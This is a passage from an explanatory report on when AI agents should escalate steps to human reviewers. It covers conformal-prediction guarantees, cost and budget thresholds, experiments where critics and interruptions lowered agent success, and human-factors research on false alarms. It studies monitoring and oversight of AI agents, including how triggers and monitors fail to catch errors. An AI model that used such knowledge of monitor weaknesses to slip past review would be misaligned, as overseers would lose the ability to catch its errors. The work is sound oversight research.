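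In the main experiments on real robots, KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right actions. The task completion rate was lower because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee doesn't cover such failures.

| Experiment | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food over several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
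| The same without help | None | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen tasks with one decision | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| The same without help | None | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo asked for help less often than a simpler method that keeps adding options until their probabilities reach a set total. When both methods produced correct plans at the same rate, the simpler one asked for help at 72% of the sorting steps and in 81% of the kitchen tasks. But KnowNo still interrupted a person in nearly every sorting run. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

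Conformal prediction keeps its guarantee even when the score is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the agent then asks for help more often and the reviewer has more work. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the share of correct plans in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. If the score contained no information, the robot could meet the guarantee only by asking almost every time.

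### Where the guarantee weakens

The 15% limit applies to all tasks together, including the ones where a person helped. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted without help in 33% of tasks. If all the wrong plans were in those unassisted tasks, about 39% of its unassisted plans would have been wrong, and the guarantee doesn't rule this out. A company deciding how far to trust an agent when the trigger doesn't call for review needs the error rate for unassisted tasks instead.

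The guarantee is also an average over kinds of task. Suppose the prediction set contains the correct action for 90% of customers with one order and only 40% of customers with duplicate orders. If one customer in ten has duplicates, the overall rate is 85% and the shop meets its target, even though the set omits the correct action for most of the customers with duplicates, who are the ones who need the trigger. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of language models should escalate, warns that its method does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups.

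The same example shows the effect of drift. If a website fault raises the share of double orders to 40%, the overall rate drops to 70%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed. New tools, new customers and model updates can also lower the rate, because the 400 examples no longer represent the cases the agent handles. The shop would have to label new cases to notice the drop, since live cases don't come with the correct action marked.

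For tasks with several steps, a guarantee at each step isn't enough. If the set misses the correct action at up to 5% of steps, every 20-step run could contain a miss. Limiting failures to 15% of 20-step runs in this way would require a limit of 0.75% per step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) therefore defines a run as covered only if the set contains the correct answer at every step. It also separates a run's risk of a miss from its chance of an escalation. A company can count escalations as they happen, but it needs the correct answers to count misses.

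KnowNo handles tasks with several steps by treating each run as one example. It scores a run by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step, and it applies the resulting cut-off at every step. Steps within a run may depend on one another, as long as whole runs come from the same distribution. The proof also covers the effect of the robot's own actions, because the robot stays on the path that the calibration runs followed while the correct option is in the set and the person chooses correctly.

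This works for sorting three toys, but the conditions are hard to meet for an agent that takes 50 steps. Someone has to label the correct action at every step of hundreds of runs. When several actions are acceptable, the proof requires the reviewer to choose whichever of them the model rated highest, which they have no reason to do unless the software ranks the options. The lowest of 50 probabilities will also usually be much lower than the lowest of three, so the cut-off falls, more options stay in the set at every step, and the agent asks for help more often.

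Lin and colleagues give further reasons why the usual assumptions are hard to maintain for agents. Earlier decisions affect which situations come up later, and whether a step was correct may depend on how the task ends. Both apply to the kettle case. Looking up the office order first is neither right nor wrong until the agent has used what it found, and a reviewer who intervenes sends the run into situations the calibration data may not contain.

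### A trigger trained on review costs

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a trigger for human review in content moderation that uses token probabilities and review costs. A language model decides whether a post or video belongs to a category such as hate or violence and answers with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if there is too little evidence, and 3 if the policy is unclear.

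A second, much simpler model estimates whether the answer is right. It uses the entropy, margin and highest probability for that digit, the language model's stated confidence, and whether its answer was 2 or 3. The researchers then tried a range of thresholds on held-out cases and kept the one with the lowest cost. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an undetected error, which they estimated from the customers a business would lose.

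The first three cost columns below show the reported results on text for five of the seven models. Each test set contained about 900 items, 135 of which the model had got wrong. The last column uses a corrected version of the cost formula, which had a fault.

| Model | No review | Best single token score | Learned trigger | Learned trigger, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $127 | $132 | $38 | $127 |
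| GPT-4o | $127 | $74 | $51 | $134 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $127 | $69 | $45 | $150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $127 | $122 | $77 | $170 |
| Qwen3-14B | $127 | $98 | $56 | $153 |

In the reported figures, the learned trigger cut costs by 29% to 71% compared with the best single token score, and for GPT-4o mini a plain token threshold cost more than no review at all. However, the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It includes losses only from errors that reviewers never saw, but then also subtracts the losses avoided by catching the others. The corrected column, calculated from the reported costs and numbers of escalations, counts each saving once. With this correction, the learned trigger saved nothing for any of the seven models.

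Under the cost rule, when a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated items are wrong. For GPT-4o mini, about 95 of the 148 escalated items were wrong, almost exactly the break-even point, and the other models fell below it. This conclusion depends on the assumed costs. The estimated loss from an error covers only the company's business and leaves out any harm to the people who see the content. If a review cost 40% as much as an error, the same escalations would have saved money for all seven models.

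The learned trigger made better use of reviewers. For GPT-4o mini, it sent 148 items to review and had an AUROC of 0.93, while the lowest-cost single token score sent 331 and had an AUROC of 0.84. For GPT-4o, the AUROC hardly changed but escalations fell from 275 to 151, so most of that improvement probably came from a better-placed threshold. Even after the correction, the learned trigger had a lower cost than the single token scores for six of the seven models. The results on video were mixed. Even by the reported figures, the learned trigger's cost was no lower for three of nine models.

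Reasoning before the answer harmed calibration here too, so Bachar and colleagues left it out of the reported results, but an agent usually needs it. Moderation is also an easier setting for a trigger because each item stands alone, has one right answer, and comes from a process that produces thousands of labelled cases.

### A fixed number of reviews

Many companies can't put a price on an error but do know how many reviews their staff can handle. They can rank the steps by risk and review the riskiest first, as many as time allows. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that this leads to the same kind of rule as a cost threshold. The best strategy accepts cases below some level of risk and rejects those above it, and only that level depends on whether the goal is to minimise cost, to keep the error rate of the accepted cases below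 a limit, or to accept a fixed share of cases with as few errors as possible.

A cost threshold and a fixed review budget behave differently when conditions change. Suppose a faulty update makes the shop's agent wrong five times as often. With a cost threshold, alarms increase and the reviewers may not keep up. With a budget of 50 reviews a day, the workload stays the same and the extra errors go through. On a quiet day, reviewers working to the budget check steps that aren't worth the dollar a review costs, which a cost threshold would not flag.

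A budget also implies a price for a review, which is the average saving from reviewing the least risky step that still gets one. In the kettle example, if that step has a 20% chance of error, reviewing it saves $4 on average. Reviewing the next step would save nearly as much, and a review costs $1, so the shop should pay for more reviewers. If the last review saves only 20 cents on average, the budget is too large.

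A live system has to decide whether to flag each step before it has seen the rest of the day's steps. The software therefore has to set a threshold from past scores, and on some days the flagged steps will exceed the review budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when alarms exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Industrial plants also set limits on alarm rates, as a later section describes.

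Ranking steps by uncertainty alone wastes part of the review budget, because steps differ in their stakes and in how much a reviewer can help. The cost rule suggests ranking them by *p* × *L* × *r* ÷ *c*, the expected loss that a review prevents per dollar spent. With the same reviewer, checking a kettle cancellation with a 45% chance of error prevents an expected loss of $9, while checking a $600 refund with a 5% chance of error prevents $20. The refund should therefore be reviewed first, even though the agent's uncertainty about it is much lower.

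Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a ranking of this kind on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of which they had made wrong on purpose. With a limit of 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected wrong answers almost every time. But ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while ranking by review value selected about 102. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because most of them were hard to correct. Fixed rules decided which errors counted as correctable, and no people took part, so the result shows what a better ranking could achieve with reviewers who never miss a correctable error.

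*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compares ways of ranking cases for human review, at budgets from 5% to 50% of cases. According to the paper, entropy reflects neither the stakes nor what the reviewer adds. In one setting, a ranking that included both beat one based on stakes alone at every budget. In a second setting, the stakes-only ranking was a strong competitor, and in a control condition the fuller ranking had no systematic advantage. A team that starts by ranking its tools by the damage they can do may therefore get much of the benefit before it computes any token scores.

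## What interrupting an agent does to its task

An accurate warning that an agent will fail improves the outcome only if someone can then prevent the failure. Some runs can no longer be saved by the time the warning comes, and interrupting a run that was going well can make it fail. A trigger can therefore predict failures accurately and still reduce the number of tasks the agent completes.

### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

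Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran the same tasks with and without interruptions. Let *p* now be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, *r* the share of those failing runs that interruptions rescue, and *d* the share of good runs that they spoil. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × (r + d) is greater than d, so interruptions help only if

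p > d ÷ (r + d)

If an interruption is as likely to spoil a good run as to rescue a failing one, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. For an agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks, interruptions help only if they are more than 19 times as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil a good one.

The table applies the condition to two experiments with a small model, Qwen-3-8B. The changes in the last row follow from the figures above them.

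| | ALFWorld, 50-task pilot | HotpotQA, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail without interruptions (*p*) | 89% | 42% |
| Failing runs rescued (*r*) | 12% | 17% |
| Good runs spoiled (*d*) | 56% | 19% |
| Failure rate needed, *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*) | 82% | 53% |
| Change in success rate | +4.5 points | −4 points |

Interruptions were much more likely to make an otherwise successful run fail on ALFWorld, but few runs there succeeded without them. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the best of four forms of interruption raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot result was in the same direction, but its estimate of *d* was rough because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without interruptions.

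Some of these runs would have ended differently anyway, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Picking the better of two complete runs would have raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotpotQA from 57% to 68%. Changes due to chance add about equally to the rescued and the spoiled runs, so they don't bias the net effect, but they inflate *r* and *d*.

Both rates also depend on the trigger. If it fires in a share *D* of failing runs and a share *F* of good ones, then

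r = D × (share of interrupted failing runs that recover)

d = F × (share of interrupted good runs that fail)

A better trigger raises *D* and lowers *F*, but it can't change how the agent responds to an interruption. Vasudev and colleagues estimated what a perfect trigger would achieve by counting only the interruptions of runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, it would raise the success rates of three agents by 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, with 11% to 18% of the failing runs recovering.

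### An accurate critic that lowered success

The trigger in these experiments was a critic, a separate small language model that reads the run so far and predicts whether it will fail. It doesn't use the agent's token probabilities. On 1,372 held-out steps from HotpotQA and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, it had an AUROC of 0.94. (The steps came from only 21 tasks, so part of that figure may reflect which tasks were hard.)

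When the critic's estimated chance of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. The table shows the best result among the four variants, which paired each intervention with either raw or recalibrated critic scores.

| Agent | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, with critic | GAIA, no critic | GAIA, with critic |
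|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotpotQA even with the least harmful variant. The critic was slightly less accurate on this agent's runs than on the others', but its AUROC was still 0.90. Much of the loss came from runs that never produced an answer. Their share rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because the agent kept retrying until it ran out of steps.

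Qwen-3-8B sometimes did the same. Asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, the agent began a search, the critic interrupted the search, and the run ended without an answer. On HotpotQA, the agent would otherwise have solved every spoiled run in its first or second step.

Changing the critic's threshold didn't stop interruptions from lowering Qwen-3-8B's success rate, which was 57% without interruptions and 54% at the best threshold. A simple rule that allowed interruptions only after the fifth step gave 53%. At the standard threshold the rate was 51%, compared with 49% when the software interrupted equally often but at random. In this setting the critic's predictions added little, and most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves.

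The success rates are stronger evidence than some of the paper's other figures. For Qwen-3-8B, the paper reports 66 rescued and 31 spoiled runs across HotpotQA and GAIA combined, even though interruptions lowered that agent's success rate on both.

### Failing runs that need different responses

Runs with the same risk of failure can need different responses. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen step, then tried letting the agent continue, handing the run to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Both kinds of case occurred throughout that range, so no threshold on predicted risk could separate them.

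Recalibration doesn't help with this. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions based on that score.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues then trained a controller on the measured results of handing over, continuing and quitting. They tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model that took over.

| Policy | Runs handed to the stronger model | Success rate |
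|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure is likely | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every run | 100% | 40% |

The controller handed over fewer runs and completed more tasks. Some of its advantage may come from better decisions about when to quit, which the experiment doesn't separate from better handovers. The approach also depends on the help being effective. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was having the model check its own answer, the controller's decisions were barely better than decisions based on the failure score.

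### Handing single steps to a stronger model

*ReDAct* tests a trigger that uses token probabilities. A small model first reasons about the situation and then, in a separate call, picks an action from a list. If the uncertainty score is too high, a stronger model does its own reasoning and chooses the action instead. The small model resumes at the next step.

The researchers recorded 100 ALFWorld runs by Qwen3-80B and had GPT-5.2 label all 2,411 steps to help them decide which tokens to score. GPT-5.2 judged 1,555 steps correct and 856 incorrect. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the incorrect steps.

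| Score | Action tokens | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Action tokens did better on every score, though only slightly on sequence probability. Twelve scores based on sampling the action repeatedly had AUROCs between 0.545 and 0.671, lower than all three action-token scores.

These labels give direct evidence about single steps, which most tests of token scores lack, but the test conditions were favourable. The agent had to copy one command from a list, so uncertainty about wording hardly affected the score. More than a third of the steps were bad, and when errors are that common, most alarms are justified even if the score is weak. The labelling instructions also counted pointless repetition as an error and reasonable exploration as correct, so the scores may partly have detected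 the agent repeating itself.

To set the threshold, the software tried every score in the 100 recorded runs and kept the one that would have brought the average number of calls to the stronger model closest to the target of five per run. In use, Qwen3-80B with GPT-5.2 made only about 3.6 calls per ALFWorld run, because the stronger model's actions changed the situations that followed, which changed the later scores. A company that sets a threshold for human review from unassisted runs could misjudge its reviewers' workload in the same way.

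For comparison, the researchers also handed over steps at random, at a rate meant to use the same budget. The table shows the results for Qwen3-80B with perplexity as the score.

| Environment and stronger model | Small model alone | Random handover | Handover on perplexity | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
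| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

On ALFWorld, handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the stronger model. But handing over decisions at random achieved between half and four fifths of the improvement in these four settings. In MiniGrid, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. With GPT-5.2 on this task, handover based on average token entropy did no better than random handover.

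Perplexity beat random handover by 2 to 4 points, but the standard deviations on ALFWorld were mostly 2 to 3 points, so no single comparison is conclusive. Because perplexity was consistently ahead, the results suggest that the score helps. In a further ALFWorld test with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.2, perplexity made 1,426 calls and random handover made only 1,099, which biases that comparison in favour of perplexity.

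Random handover works because the stronger model usually chooses at least as well as the small one at any step. Human reviewers are too expensive to call at random, so a trigger for human review is justified only by the few extra points it gains over random handover. On ALFWorld, most handovers triggered by uncertainty also came late in the run, after the small model had gone wrong, when a human reviewer would have the longest transcript to read.

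### Finding the step where help works

Li and colleagues measured the effect of offering help at different steps of a task. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, on a simulated store called WebShop, and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. For every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, offered one of four kinds of help, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

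The help was always a message inserted into the text the agent reads. It contained the model's own reflection on its progress, a critique from a checker, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on the agent's past failures.

Token-based scores predicted moderately well which runs would fail. A classifier that combined 14 of them over a whole AppWorld run had an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. The scores were much worse at identifying the steps where help would improve the result. Li and colleagues ranked the steps of each failed run by uncertainty and by how much help at that step improved the result. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best score had a median correlation of only 0.15, and every score had a negative correlation in at least a quarter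 of the runs.

That best score was the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its step was right. The step it ranked highest was the most helpful one more often than a random step was, but the score was among the worst at identifying failing runs. A team that chose its score by run-level AUROC, as most published tests would suggest, would probably have rejected it.

The best time to help an agent can also differ from when it makes its mistake. In the recoverable runs, a judge placed the first error in the last third, but help worked best in the middle. Help also improved results less at steps judged incorrect than at steps judged correct. Advice has to arrive early enough to change what the agent does next. However, a pause just before an irreversible action, such as a refund, can still prevent the damage.

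Every kind of help lowered the completion rate when inserted at a random step of a successful AppWorld run, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor that uses all 14 scores to predict how much helping at each step would change the result. To limit the harm, they set the threshold so that the monitor would interrupt only 5% to 30% of successful training runs.

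The next table compares this monitor with a perplexity trigger like the one in *ReDAct*, with both acting during the run. The WebShop figures are scores out of 100 for how well the purchase matched the request, and the others are success rates.

| Environment and agent | No help | Perplexity trigger | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
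| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The monitor's average gain here was 6.9 points, about twice that of the perplexity trigger. The average rises to 7.8 points with the inclusion of six more tests, in which the monitor reviewed a finished run and rolled it back to an earlier step. The figures in the table are the relevant ones for a live shop, because it can't roll back a refund.

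When the cap let the monitor interrupt almost every run, its gain was smaller in nine of the twelve tests. The cap is not a guarantee, though, since new runs may differ from the training runs. The monitor also has to be trained on replayed runs for each agent, type of task and kind of help, which requires an environment that can be reset thousands of times.

A narrower experiment also supports limiting interruptions. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an ALFWorld agent outdated or missing observations and trained a policy to decide when to look again. The policy predicts whether something is wrong and, separately, whether the task will succeed with and without another look. Across 300 test runs, success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more runs, and the policy never interrupted a run whose observations were correct. The researchers introduced the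 errors themselves, and real faults may be harder to recognise.

### When a person gives the help

In all of these experiments, the help came from models, scripted experts, fresh observations or inserted messages, so their values of *r* and *d* can't be assumed to apply to human review. A person may know something the agent can't find out, or may see that a flagged step is fine and leave it alone. A person can also misread the situation or respond inconsistently, whereas most of the automatic helpers were consistent.

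*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested human involvement during an agent's run. It analysed the results of 248 participants, who worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step. In some groups, participants checked each action before it ran and could approve it, give feedback so that the agent tried again, or specify a different action. The table covers the two groups in which the agent's plan stayed unchanged.

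| Task | Correct result, agent alone | Correct result, person checks each step |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 0% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 78% | 72% |
| Booking a television repair | 44% | 42% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 89% |
| Booking flights | 98% | 91% |
| Planning a trip | 6% | 23% |
| Average | 54% | 53% |

Checking each step made a statistically significant difference only in the trip task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even there, most results were still wrong. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one, so checking its actions one at a time didn't expose the missing transaction.

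The 124 participants who checked the agent's actions intervened often, specifying an action themselves 445 times and giving feedback 254 times. Other groups could edit the agent's plan, and they made some good plans worse. When no one checked the actions afterwards, success at setting alarms fell from 95% to 75%.

This experiment tests constant supervision, since participants saw every action and the agent never chose when to ask. The KnowNo experiments come closer to an escalation trigger because the robot decided when to ask, but the person could answer just by choosing an option.

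*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varies how many times an agent in a Minecraft-style game must fail before it asks an expert for help. When the agent was making a stone pickaxe, waiting for three failures instead of one cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%, but waiting longer made the success rate fall sharply. On the easier task of making a wooden sword, the agent could wait for five failures and still succeed every time. Counting failures is simple and needs no token probabilities, but it suits only tasks where a failed attempt does no damage.

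The agent also has to use the answer. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with different levels of human participation, found that participation improved results for most, but not all, capable agents. The wording of the request may also matter. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) sets up a way to test this for robots by sending each of 321 requests for help to two listeners, one with an expert's information and one with a novice's.

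### Approving, rejecting and correcting

If an agent pauses for approval, the reviewer approves the action, and the software resumes from the saved state, the agent reads exactly the same text as it would have without the pause. A false alarm then only delays the run. False alarms were more disruptive in the experiments with the critic, where each one either undid an action or added a warning, so even an agent that had made no mistake had to respond.

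Suppose 10% of the shop's runs fail, and the trigger fires in 60% of the failing runs and 40% of the good ones. All figures in this comparison are invented.

| | Automatic correction | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted failing runs rescued | 20% | 50% |
| Interrupted good runs spoiled | 10% | 2% |
| Gain from rescued runs | +1.2 points | +3.0 points |
| Loss from spoiled runs | −3.6 points | −0.7 points |
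| Change in success rate | −2.4 points | +2.3 points |

More than half of the difference comes from not interrupting good runs. The advantage depends on reviewers rarely changing correct actions, which He and colleagues give some reason to doubt. On the three tasks the agent handled best alone, results were 6 or 7 points worse when people checked each step, though these differences were not statistically significant.

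Rejecting an action is riskier for the rest of the run. If the reviewer refuses the kettle cancellation without giving a reason, the agent has to guess what was wrong, much as it did after the critic undid its last action. It might try the other order, ask the customer, or give up. A correction such as "ask which address the customer wants" gives the agent more information, but it also changes the text the agent reads from then on, so a mistaken correction can mislead it.

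Even an approval can go wrong if the reviewer takes too long. If an agent pauses for approval to cancel a pending order, the order may have shipped an hour later. The software should check the order's status again before it carries out an approved cancellation. It should return the case to the agent only if something has changed, which avoids adding a new message to every approved run.

Success rates also leave out the main benefit of a rejection. If a reviewer stops the agent from cancelling the wrong order and the agent then gives up, most benchmarks record the same failure as if it had cancelled the order, even though the customer is much better off. *HAS-Bench* separately checks, on 35 tasks, whether the agent carries out any protected action without approval. For an agent that moves money or deletes files, a trigger that stops it before the damaging step could therefore be worth having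 even if it doesn't raise the success rate.

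## How people respond to alarms that are often false

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, which depends partly on how often the alarms are right. People learn this rate and change how they respond to later alarms. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with students.

### Two detectors in series

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories as pairs of detectors. An automated monitor alerts a person, who then looks at the evidence and decides whether something is wrong. Each detector has a sensitivity and a criterion. Sensitivity (*d*′) is the distance between the bell curves for good and bad cases, as in the earlier calculation for uncertainty scores. The criterion, which for the trigger is the threshold, is how strong the evidence must be before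 the detector treats a case as bad.

A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the criterion according to the precision of the alarms, *P*. Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, the best criterion is

c = ln((1 − P) ÷ P) ÷ d′

The table applies this to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.

| Precision of the alarms | Best criterion | Flagged bad steps caught | Flagged good steps wrongly rejected |
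|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 24% | 0.58 | 66% | 6% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row. When most alarms are false, an ambiguous case is probably fine, so approving it is usually correct, but this lets more of the real errors through. The formula treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. If a missed error is 19 times as bad, the best criterion at 5% precision is again zero, and the reviewer should catch 84% of real errors.

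The criterion shift reduces the benefit of a more sensitive trigger. In the first section's example, the trigger flagged 30 of 50 bad steps along with 95 good ones, so precision was 24% and this reviewer would catch about 20 errors. If the shop lowered the threshold until the trigger fired on 30% of good steps, it would flag about 42 bad steps and 285 good ones under the same bell-curve model. Precision would fall to 13%, and the reviewer would catch only 52% of the flagged errors, or about 22. The shop would have 327 alarms instead of 125 and stop about two more errors.

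These figures assume that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the trigger's. When experimenters gave an alarm and a human monitor overlapping information, the pair became less sensitive as the overlap grew. A reviewer who has only the agent's information may find the two kettle orders just as hard to tell apart.

### Ignoring alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning after earlier warnings have proved false. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening people with an electric shock. In one procedure, participants received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock came. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz designed further experiments to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour.

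People may also respond to only some of the alarms. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or none.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. At 24% precision, a person who matches by responding to a random 24% of alarms makes the right choice 64% of the time, whereas ignoring every alarm would be right 76% of the time. Responding to every alarm would at least mean examining every flagged error. In the shop, matching would mean examining 30 of the 125 alarms, about seven of them justified, and leaving 23 flagged errors unexamined. Pausing the agent until someone responds prevents people from ignoring an alarm, but they can still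 approve the action without checking it.

People do not always stop responding to alarms that are often false. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer found that participants only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, and kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout. Participants had particular trouble ignoring these warnings when the display combined them with the information they were judging.

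Research on driving is similarly mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed dashcam videos to 46 young drivers and asked them to indicate which side a hazard was on. Drivers responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard appeared when a beep came half a second before it, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the hazard came together. Every video in that experiment contained a hazard, so none of the beeps was a false alarm. Song and Wolfe cite repeated findings that false alarms make people respond less often, but they also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

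### Missing what is rare

People who inspect every case themselves also miss more targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, traces it to work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. The likely causes, according to Cox, are that searchers require stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one.

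The best evidence that this affects experts comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

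| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The difference in false positives was not statistically significant.

A change of criterion alone doesn't explain these figures well. Under the bell-curve model, a shift large enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false positives from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, or the laboratory session may have helped them in some other way. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways besides prevalence, though they think motivation was probably higher in the clinic.

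When a person reviews only flagged steps, the prevalence of bad steps among those they see equals the trigger's precision. A trigger that raises this share from 5% to 24% should therefore make the reviewer more likely to spot each bad step, and should also reduce the number of steps to check.

Reviewers may miss a rare kind of error even if errors are common overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who mostly sees wrong order numbers could similarly overlook a wrong refund amount when the order number is correct.

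Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Evans and colleagues suggest auditing performance by inserting cases with known answers. A company using an agent could do this to estimate its reviewer's catch rate directly.

### Compliance and reliance

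Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions while it is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that compliance should depend only on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. False alarms lower precision, so they should make people slower or less willing to act on an alarm. Misses make silence less trustworthy, so they should make people keep checking for themselves.

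Eye movements support part of this account. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested alarms that were 60% reliable. Alarms prone to misses drew participants' eyes away from their surveillance task, while alarms prone to false alarms made participants slower to look at the system after an alert.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested both effects on 32 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and students had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials.

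| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the alarm | | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Failures on which it sounded | | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Students' sensitivity to failures (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
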